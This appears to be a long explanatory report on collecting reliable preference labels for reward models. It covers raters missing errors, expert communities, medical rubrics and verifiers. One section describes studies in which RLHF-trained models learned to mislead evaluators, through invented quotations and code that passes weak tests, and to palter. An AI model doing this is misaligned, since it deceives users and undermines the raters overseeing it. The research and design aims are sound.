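The crowdworkers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate, but the authors found the most errors in them. Assertiveness is therefore a confounder, meaning that it distorts accuracy ratings by influencing raters separately from accuracy itself. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate.

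Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about one in five of the errors under no instruction and one in eleven under the authoritative instruction. Those figures combine four raters by majority vote, which leaves out errors that only one of them noticed. If all the errors were equally hard to spot, a single rater would have caught about 30% and 18%, respectively. The 18% is below the break-even point in the constructed example. These raters had been told to look for errors, and people asked only which answer they prefer may well notice fewer.

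The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the team paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings across its experiments were just over £13 an hour, so raters probably spent about three minutes on each pair, in which they had to check both answers for every type of error.

Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity of language at 0.53. The first correlation doesn't show whether confident answers were better or good answers seemed more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to treat confidence as quality.

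The study has considerable limits. The models date from 2023 and had between 6 and 52 billion parameters. The "experts" were the authors, who knew the hypothesis and weren't specialists in the subjects of the texts. The 300 examples were split among five instructions, about 60 for each, so the authors' rates are based on roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors, and the order of those rates could be due to chance. The gap between the authors and the crowdworkers on the authoritative answers is too large to be due to chance.

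### Programmers who could run the code

People with relevant training and the means to check should do better. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* with 12 programmers, mostly students. For each question, the programmers compared the accepted answer from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with one from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The two answers had the same visual formatting. The programmers could search the web and run code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Working for 20 minutes each, they produced 56 pairs of ratings on eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly.

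Their preferences carried some information about accuracy. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated it more correct on average, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. But they failed to recognise a wrong ChatGPT answer 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so someone choosing among them at random would pick a wrong one about 63% of the time. The 77% figure comes from only about 20 choices, so the difference from 63% may be chance. Still, there is no sign that the programmers favoured ChatGPT mainly on the questions it got right.

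The constructed example assumes that people who spot an error always reject the answer, which may not hold. Wrong ChatGPT answers won about 27% of all comparisons (77% of 35%). If programmers reached all eight questions equally often, wrong answers won about 43% of the comparisons in which ChatGPT was wrong, slightly more than the 39% of errors programmers missed. A few programmers may have preferred an answer they knew was flawed, but with so few people the difference could also be noise.

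Kabir and colleagues asked the 12 programmers why they had missed errors. Seven pointed to ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions, and six to their own lack of expertise. But the team found no significant relation between a programmer's familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it, though a study this small could easily miss one. The team also observed that programmers often missed errors when checking meant running code in a development environment or reading long documentation. The effort needed to check an answer may therefore matter as much as what the rater knows.

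### When training exploits what raters miss

The wrong answers so far came from models that nobody had trained against these raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

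For the passages, the researchers used two reward models in training, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot found that human evaluators also rely on a few simple tests.

The team hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students experienced in Python. The team dropped applicants who did badly in a trial and paid more for correct judgments. Evaluators had three minutes per passage question and ten minutes per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

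| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct. The evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

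These results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so neither model could learn what was true, and only persuasion was left to improve. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

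Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the passages with the general reward. They supplied the missing text, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the change of model or prompting may partly explain the difference in misleading behaviour.

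They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. Wen's team defended the limited information as deliberate, since real judges can't check long sources either. The human results still show that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way. They don't establish how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the published increases probably overestimate it.

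Both papers support giving the reward access to evidence. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead of apparent correctness. The models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with the top evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

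### What stronger models change

Current models are far better than those in the three main studies, so findings such as Kabir and colleagues' that 52% of ChatGPT's programming answers contained errors no longer describe them. But a reward model's labels depend on the share of errors that raters catch, and that share doesn't necessarily rise as errors become rarer. Once models stop contradicting themselves and inventing obvious nonsense, the remaining errors are mainly those that take knowledge or a lookup to find. The gap between 20% and 60% in the constructed example could then widen.

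In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts in life-cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal, judged that 37.2% of the models' answers contained something incorrect or misleading. The rate ranged from 25% for the best models to 62.5% for the worst. An answer was counted even if it had only one flaw.

Raters without that knowledge have to judge accuracy by other signs, some of which are nearly useless. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), every model's answers scored well on relevance to the question, but relevance and correctness correlated at only 0.08 across individual answers. As a rough estimate, someone who always chose the more relevant of two answers would pick the more correct one about 53% of the time.

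A confident tone is also a poor sign of accuracy. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) compared how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded with the model's internal certainty, using political statements that journalists had fact-checked. People's impressions of assertiveness closely followed the wording but were only weakly related to the model's certainty, so a rater who trusts the more confident-sounding answer isn't reliably choosing the one the model is more certain about.

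Other signs can mislead in the same way. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible, and overlooked factual errors in the answers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels attributing a text to a person or an AI biased people's judgments of faulty reasoning more than they biased language models' judgments. Designers can easily prevent that bias by hiding the source.

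### What expertise adds, and what it doesn't

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. But people can't report errors they never noticed, so this kind of evidence overstates how many they catch.

Even experts can miss errors they don't check for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They had deliberate strategies, such as checking whether information came from the text or from a figure, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others noticed wrong citations by accident. A historian who knows the Council of Constance well may likewise approve a footnote to a nonexistent book because they didn't look it up.

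Most of these experts preferred an answer with stated limits over an unreliable attempt, whereas general raters often penalise uncertainty. Experts may therefore help on pairs like the constructed example even when they miss the error, because they are less likely to choose the confident answer by default.

Expert labels can also mix accuracy with presentation. Reviewers of the life-cycle answers said they might mark an accurate answer as misleading or incorrect because of its explanation or formatting. Experts also make mistakes on hard cases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark of factual consistency in which 35 of 80 examples had wrong human labels. Those 80 were examples where the three best automatic methods all disagreed with the label, so the error rate for ordinary examples would be much lower.

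Some labels don't express a judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, received ratings across the entire scale, and argues that people may have no real preference about routine factual answers. Designers can find such prompts by showing the same pair to the same rater a few weeks apart. If the rater's choice changes, checking the facts is more useful than collecting another vote.

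### A rule for sorting prompts

A designer can sort prompts by asking these questions in order.

1. Is there a right answer, or at least a wrong one? If both answers are sound and differ only in style, ask the people who will read them.
2. Can a procedure settle which answer is right? If so, use it as a verifier, and ask people to compare only the answers that pass.
3. Can non-experts find the errors with the source and the time they will actually have? Test this in a pilot. If they can, use them.
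4. Can experts find the errors under the same test? If so, use experts. If not, don't treat anyone's preference as evidence of accuracy for that prompt.

The pilot uses pairs in which one answer contains a known error and has the more appealing style. The designer counts how often the wrong answer wins. In the constructed example, it would win 28% of the time with the better raters and 56% with the worse ones. With 100 independent judgments, the margin of error is about 9 or 10 points, so a result of 45% isn't low enough to show that the wrong answer wins less than half the time. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, the limit should be far lower than half. The designer should also report results by subject, because the average can look good even if raters miss nearly every error in one subject.

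Producing the wrong answers needn't take much expert time. *Can We Trust the Judges?* used an AI pipeline to introduce factual errors of increasing severity into answers, and expert reviewers in a blind test judged the results about as good as versions written by human experts. The statistical support was borderline, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so a pilot should include some real mistakes from the model that designers plan to train. Designers should repeat the pilot after training, since the model may then make errors that the same raters miss.

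A language model should have to pass the same pilot as a human judge before it counts as a verifier. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that nearly all the model judges became more likely to reject an answer when true but disruptive statements were inserted into the reasoning that accompanied it, which suggests that fluent reasoning had helped persuade them.

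Applied to some of the earlier examples, the rule gives these results.

| Prompt | How to check accuracy | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates from a list and keep the order | Run the code on a list where order matters | Verifier |
| Summarise a one-page article | Read the article | Non-experts who have the article |
| When did the Council of Constance end? | Look it up in a reliable reference work | Non-experts who have the entry |
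| Is grapefruit juice safe with simvastatin? | Apply knowledge of the drug, including timing | Pharmacists or physicians |
| Which treatment is better when trials conflict? | Weigh the evidence and its uncertainty | Experts in that field |
| Which of two correct explanations of a p-value is clearer? | No accuracy check needed | Students who will use it |

Many prompts belong in more than one row. If a programmer asks for working code and an explanation of why it is fast, tests can check the code but an expert has to judge the explanation. Specialists can catch prompts in the wrong row by checking a random sample, as in the audit of existing data. If specialists often reverse the non-experts' choice because of an error, designers should move the whole subject to expert raters.

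## Collecting judgments from an expert community

Once designers know which prompts need experts, they can collect judgments for free from the many communities whose members already vote on each other's answers. They can instead pay members to rate answers chosen for the purpose.

### What votes measure

On Reddit and on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, a designer can treat the higher-scoring of two answers as the preferred one. But a score depends on how many people saw an answer as well as on what they thought of it. Roughly,

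score = views × (share of viewers who vote it up − share who vote it down).

Suppose a quick answer reaches 1,000 readers and earns 4 net upvotes per 100 readers, for a score of 40. A better answer posted six hours later earns 10 per 100 but reaches only 300 readers, so it scores 30. Ranking the pair by score puts the quick answer first, even though the later one earned net upvotes at 2.5 times the rate. Sites that list the highest-scoring answers first widen the gap, because early votes bring an answer more views. Comparing only answers posted at about the same time reduces the problem.

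Members also vote for jokes where the rules allow them, and for answers that confirm what they already think. Accuracy affects votes more when members can check it. A programmer can run a piece of code and see it fail, so broken code tends to attract downvotes and corrections. Someone reading legal advice about another state mostly has to judge it by how it sounds. Votes on programming answers also go out of date as software libraries change.

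On r/AskHistorians, moderators remove answers that fall short of the community's standards, often before many people have voted. This helps readers, but it removes much of the information about accuracy from the votes. Suppose members post 100 answers, 40 sound and 60 with serious errors. Two answers picked at random have a 48% chance of including exactly one sound answer. If moderators remove 54 of the 60 bad answers, the chance falls to 23%, and if they remove 58, it falls to 9%. Votes on the remaining answers mostly compare one sound answer with another, so a model that predicts those votes well, as PrefPalette does, may have had little chance to learn what the moderators reject.

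Moderators' removals are probably the best accuracy labels an expert community produces. A designer could ask the moderators for removed answers and the reason for each removal, then pair each removed answer with surviving answers to the same question. The reasons matter because moderators also remove jokes and correct answers that lack detail.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

Commissioned ratings let designers choose who judges each pair of answers. In MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, two crowdworkers and two screened experts with graduate degrees judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers written by six language models. The raters recorded an overall preference, whether it was slight or clear, and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with their reasons.

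Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the overall preferences of experts and crowdworkers. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time about whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two were tied. To avoid settling disagreements within a group by an arbitrary rule, Jha then compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

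Noise alone could produce those differences, even if expertise had no effect. Suppose that on every pair of answers, each rater, expert or not, picks the first with probability 65%, the second with 20% and a tie with 15%. Two raters then agree 48.5% of the time, close to the experts' actual rate. When both groups are unanimous, they still differ 23% of the time and pick opposite winners 14% of the time. This is only a rough check, because real pairs aren't all alike. A proper check would compare two experts with two other experts, but MultiPref has only two experts per pair.

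Some evidence suggests that the experts' and crowdworkers' judgments differ systematically. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The models may have learned preferences like the crowdworkers', perhaps because developers trained them on similar labels, or the experts' labels may be noisier.

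Both groups' labels rank the six language models in the same order. Jha expects the choice of raters to matter more for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs, but didn't test this by training one on each group's labels. Random differences between the groups would partly average out in training. If experts consistently penalise false claims that crowdworkers miss, that difference would remain, and the two reward models would learn different weights for accuracy. Training a reward model on each group's truthfulness judgments and testing both on pairs with known errors would answer the question better than comparing overall preferences.

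Having four raters per pair is useful even if the groups don't differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict about as large a score gap on pairs that divided MultiPref's raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used the raters' agreement to correct this. Their method takes several pairs, ranks them by how strongly the raters agreed, and trains the model to give larger gaps to pairs higher in the ranking. For two pairs, let g₁ be the winner's score minus the loser's where raters were unanimous, and g₂ the same gap where they were divided. The model's probability for the correct ranking is

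P = e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1).

If g₁ is 2 and g₂ is 0.5, P is 0.46. If the two gaps are swapped, P is 0.14, so training to raise P tends to give the unanimous pair the larger gap. With a single pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The method raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and it matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' own statements of "slight" or "clear" helped much less, and using the time they took to answer didn't help. However, a pair would still get a large gap if all four raters missed an error in it.

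Specialists annotated 54.0% of the 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the NVIDIA dataset that followed HelpSteer2. These samples cover code (21.9% of the dataset), languages other than English (19.9%), and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (12.2%). The remaining 46.0% are general.

Scale AI supplied all the ratings except the multilingual ones, which came from Translated. Scale AI's raters often gave strong verdicts, while Translated's more often called an answer only "slightly better". The team suspects that the two companies trained their raters differently, although the tasks also differed. If designers weight each pair by the stated strength of the preference, as the team did with its earlier pairs, one company's raters could have twice the influence just because of how they use the scale. Designers can avoid this by comparing strength only among verdicts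 from the same rater.

### Separate marks and written reasons

A single overall preference is the easiest judgment to collect, but it doesn't show whether a historian rejected an answer for its facts or its prose. Asking for separate marks on accuracy and presentation recovers some of that information, but the designer then has to decide how to combine the marks.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied how peer reviewers combine marks on separate criteria into an overall rating. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, marked each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and gave an overall rating. Contribution predicted the overall rating best, but reviewers combined the marks in different ways. Under a simplified model of how the conference decides, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the marks as the community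 does on average. Experts can therefore agree on every mark and still prefer different answers. A designer would see this only by collecting the marks.

A weighted sum may also misdescribe how experts think. Suppose a historian's overall score is the lower of the marks for accuracy and presentation, each out of 5. If nearly every answer in the data gets 5 for accuracy, the overall score follows presentation, and a linear regression gives presentation nearly all the weight. The fitted formula would then give a high score to a beautifully written answer with an accuracy mark of 1, which the historian would score 1. Kitch and Shah prove that a linear fit can reverse the importance of two criteria when some combinations of marks are rare. Their method assumes only that a higher mark never lowers the overall score, and departs from a weighted sum when the data support it. With a small dataset,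 the community may find it simpler to set a rule in advance, such as a minimum accuracy mark that good writing cannot offset.

Instructions matter as much as the form. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, three experts judged correctness separately from preference. After the team improved the instructions, the share of unanimous correctness judgments rose from 61% to 75%.

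Written reasons take longer but show what a rater noticed. HelpSteer3 includes them, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used them to check language models that explain their choices. Models often picked the answer people preferred but gave flawed reasons, at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Checking only preference labels would miss these errors. In one example, a model chose the same account of the French Revolution as the human rater but called both accounts factually correct, while the rater had rejected the other one for historical inaccuracies.

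The researchers then trained models with a bonus for giving reasons that matched the human ones, and these models predicted preferences better than models trained on the labels alone. Human reasons also make it easier to check a model's reasons. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5 mini correctly told sound reasons from flawed ones 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with a human's. A match shows only that the model identified the same points as the rater, so reasons from a rater who missed the error wouldn't help.

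### HealthBench and physicians' rubrics

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain before seeing which answer they prefer. OpenAI used this method on a large scale for HealthBench, a test of AI health advice released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and some by people trying to provoke bad answers. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Results are grouped into seven themes and five aspects of behaviour (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025).

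Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets it. The score is

score = points from all criteria met / total positive points available.

Here is an invented rubric for the patient who asked about simvastatin and grapefruit juice.

| Criterion | Points | Plain, correct answer | Reassuring, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to avoid the juice | +8 | Met | Not met |
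| Says that spacing them out does not help | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests asking about a different statin | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Says the juice is safe at another time of day | −9 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 15/18 = 83% | −7/18 = −39% |

A pharmacist has to write this rubric only once, and a model without the pharmacist's knowledge can then apply it to any number of answers. But whether the rubric prioritizes accuracy depends on how many points each criterion is worth. Suppose the pharmacist adds ten criteria worth 3 points each for extra detail, such as other foods to avoid and symptoms to watch for. A long answer that meets all ten but still contains the false reassurance would score 23/48 (48%), while the short, correct answer would fall to 15/48 (31%).

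*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its physicians assigned weights to the criteria without explaining them, and because nothing formally links the criteria to clinical guidelines or the strength of the evidence. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, though a guideline may not cover a patient's situation. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment in which vague criteria led raters to interpret a rubric differently from one another or fall back on a general impression. A criterion such as "addresses medication safety" leaves more room for this than "says to avoid grapefruit juice".

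### How often physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Nearly every pairing of an answer with a criterion had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairings.

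Chance could account for much of that agreement. The physicians said "yes" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases and disagree in the other 35.4%. The physicians disagreed in 22.5%, so on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they score about 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, so their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure its skill as a grader.

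Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad answers. When they analysed disagreement alone, the choice of criterion explained only 4–7% of it. They found no reliable difference between any two medical specialties.

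Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that an answer should admit it. They disagree more when they don't know the patient's age or what other medicines the patient takes, perhaps because each physician makes different assumptions about the missing details. Designers can often supply these details before paying anyone to judge the answers. They should still keep some incomplete prompts, since real patients leave things out, and add a criterion for whether the answer asks for the missing details. These steps would remove only some of the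 disagreement, because the labels explain about 3% of its variation. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician judged the same case twice.

### Later medical rubrics

HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask about their work. It has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and its score adjusts for length so that longer answers don't gain an unfair advantage (*InclusionMed*, 2026). OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this test, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

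The results in *ClinConsensus* make that claim easier to interpret. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. They asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases and had other physicians mark the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Either these physicians overlooked a great deal, or the rubrics required far more than a competent physician would write. If the latter is true, a model can beat physicians by being more thorough without being more accurate.

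Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average as a threshold. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria earns

credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21,

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn about 5% and all 30 earn full credit. This stops an answer from collecting credit for a few scattered points. It doesn't stop a dangerous answer from passing, because all 30 criteria count equally and an answer can meet ten while missing the one about the drug interaction. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

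PhysicianBench is stricter because an AI agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to succeed at it. The benchmark has 100 tasks involving electronic health records, with 670 checkpoints in all. Programs check the state of the record, and rubrics cover the reasoning and documentation. A sensible compromise for an expert community is to make a few accuracy criteria compulsory and add up the scores on the others.

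### What experts can and can't explain

Rubrics rely on experts being able to state what they value. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether they can with nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. Three worked in language technology and six in the IT industry. The experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and why they scored some examples as they did. The team then tried several ways of making a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores exactly.

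One method edited the model's parameters using information about the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background worsened the match for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, helped one, and made no difference for the other. Training on an expert's actual scores sometimes helped far more, raising the match for one expert from 9% to 46%. The experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have partly rationalised their scores when they stated their criteria. The editing method may also be a poor way to teach a model written rules, and a stronger model might use the same criteria well.

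The edited models matched 36% of the scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to the outside knowledge and personal values that judging innovativeness requires. But random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time, so 4% suggests that the models consistently scored innovativeness too high or too low, which is little evidence of how subjective it is.

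When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of scores, which could be as few as eight given these percentages. No score moved by more than a point, so an expert could still rank a strong proposal above a weak one both times.

These experts were judging commercial promise, which has no answer key, so their results are little evidence of whether a historian can explain why a date is wrong. But for matters of judgment, the results support collecting experts' decisions on real examples as well as their stated criteria.

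### Averaging experts or keeping their differences

Two experts may disagree because one made a mistake, because they belong to different schools of thought, or because they prefer different styles of prose. A designer can usually tell which by showing each expert the other's reasons and sources and asking them to judge again.

| Cause of disagreement | What happens on the second judgment | What to record |
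|---|---|---|
| Factual error, such as 1417 for the end of the Council of Constance | One expert changes their verdict after seeing the source | The corrected verdict |
| Schools of thought, such as how far Germany was to blame for the First World War | Both keep their verdicts and can cite respected work | Both verdicts and how many experts hold each |
| Taste, such as narrative or analysis | They agree on the claims and differ about the writing | The preference of the intended readers |
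| Inconsistency | An expert's verdict changes without new evidence | An average over more experts |

The case for averaging is strongest for inconsistency. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of n raters with independent errors has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If r is roughly 0.36, the chance-corrected agreement among HealthBench's physicians, then the average rating has a reliability of 0.63 with three physicians and 0.74 with five. Averaging also keeps one expert's personal preoccupation from becoming the community's standard.

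But averaging loses legitimate differences. If 60% of historians favour one interpretation, a language model trained to maximise the score can learn to give it to every reader. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions instead. For each pair of answers, the share of functions that score an answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60–40, five equally weighted functions match them exactly when three score the majority's answer higher and two score the other higher. With a single function, the share is either 0% or 100%, so it is off by at least 40 percentage points.

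Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. The method also doesn't require knowing who gave which label. A developer can train one language model on each function, then show readers several answers or combine them into one that explains the dispute.

In an expert community, the method risks preserving mistakes as if they were differences of opinion. If 40% of raters miss a dosing error, the method is meant to produce a set of reward functions in which 40% prefer the dangerous answer. Halpern and colleagues show that designers can drop functions that differ sharply from the other raters with little loss in how well the set matches the raters' split, but this could make the problem worse if a dropped function represents the only pharmacist. Designers should therefore correct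 factual errors first and preserve only the disagreements that remain.

### A plan for a history forum

Suppose a forum for historians wants preference data for its own reward model. The illustrative figures below show what the forum would spend money on.

The designers collect 2,000 questions from the forum, with two answers each, and fill in any missing details. In 1,200 pairs the main issue is factual, and in 800 it is interpretation or writing. About half of the factual pairs should contain exactly one answer with a serious error. If errors occurred naturally in only 15% of pairs, as in the earlier audit example, just 180 factual pairs would have one, so the designers plant some errors and search for others. They keep 400 factual pairs for testing. The remaining 1,600 pairs are too few to train a good reward model from scratch, so they start from an existing one.

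Two historians of the relevant period judge each factual pair independently, with 20 minutes to check sources. They list any false claims, cite the evidence, and then say which answer reads better if they ignore the errors. They can answer "could not verify", because a forced guess would be mistaken for knowledge. Half of them see the two answers in the opposite order, in case the order affects their judgment. The language models in Jha's study reversed their verdict on 24–45% of pairs when the order changed.

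If the two historians disagree about an error, a third reads both sets of reasons and has 30 minutes to settle it. If the third can't, the pair being compared moves to the interpretive group. Three historians judge each pair in that group, spending 10 minutes each, and the designers keep any disagreement among their judgments.

| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 45 pairs × 5 historians × 20 minutes | 75 |
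| Factual pairs | 1,200 pairs × 2 historians × 20 minutes | 800 |
| Third opinions on a quarter of these | 300 pairs × 30 minutes | 150 |
| Interpretation and writing | 800 pairs × 3 historians × 10 minutes | 400 |
| Repeat judgments to measure consistency | 100 judgments × 15 minutes | 25 |
| Total | | 1,450 |

The rest of the study goes ahead only if the pilot's results are good enough. The threshold for agreement must be hard to reach by chance. If only 10% of answers contained an error, two historians who each marked 10% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. The designers therefore put a known error in half the pilot answers, which lowers chance agreement to about 50%, and require historians to agree 80% of the time on whether an answer contains an error. This equals an agreement score of 0.6 after correcting for chance. The designers also count how many of the known errors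 each historian finds. If either result is too low, they rewrite the instructions and run the pilot again.

At $60 an hour, the plan costs $87,000. At the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its experts, it costs $362,500. Pay varies even more than these two rates suggest. Zheng and colleagues report that their physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, plus 2 to 4 hours on review, for a total cost of about 1.6 million yuan. Across 2,500 cases, that is 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or roughly $6, though they describe the total as approximate.

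If a historian needs four hours to write a rubric, that is as long as six factual comparisons take at 40 minutes each. A rubric would therefore save time only for questions where the designers expect to compare more than about six pairs of answers, such as those that newcomers ask every week.

Cutting checking time from 20 minutes to 5 would save 600 hours on the factual pairs, but a historian would then have to judge many claims from memory. The crowdworkers who had roughly three minutes per pair caught about one error in five.

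## Giving accuracy its own reward signal

Two historians with 20 minutes each can check a pair of answers, but nobody can check every answer a language model writes during training. A reward model fitted to the historians' labels can score them all, but it will miss any error that its network can't detect. Designers can instead measure accuracy with a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without using anyone's preferences, and combine the result with a preference score.

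Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, lists fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers among the automatic sources of reward. Wu writes that rewards taken directly from these sources are simpler and usually more stable than a trained reward model, but that each fits only a narrow task.

### Four kinds of verifier

For code, the verifier is a set of tests. One of the two answers about removing duplicates from a Python list while keeping the order uses `list(set(items))`. On `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, it normally returns `[1, 2, 3]` instead of the correct `[3, 1, 2]`, so this test exposes the error. On `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, both answers return `[1, 2, 3]`, so a verifier with only that test would pass them both. Tests take very little compute to run, but someone has to think of the right ones. They also don't check whether the explanation that comes with the code is true.

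When a question has a short known answer, the verifier can compare the response with it, and the result depends on the matching rule. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examined a method called FAITH, whose reward model accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Under that rule, "either 1417 or 1418" counts as a correct date for the end of the Council of Constance. A check on the final answer also ignores the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a right-or-wrong check of the answer would miss.

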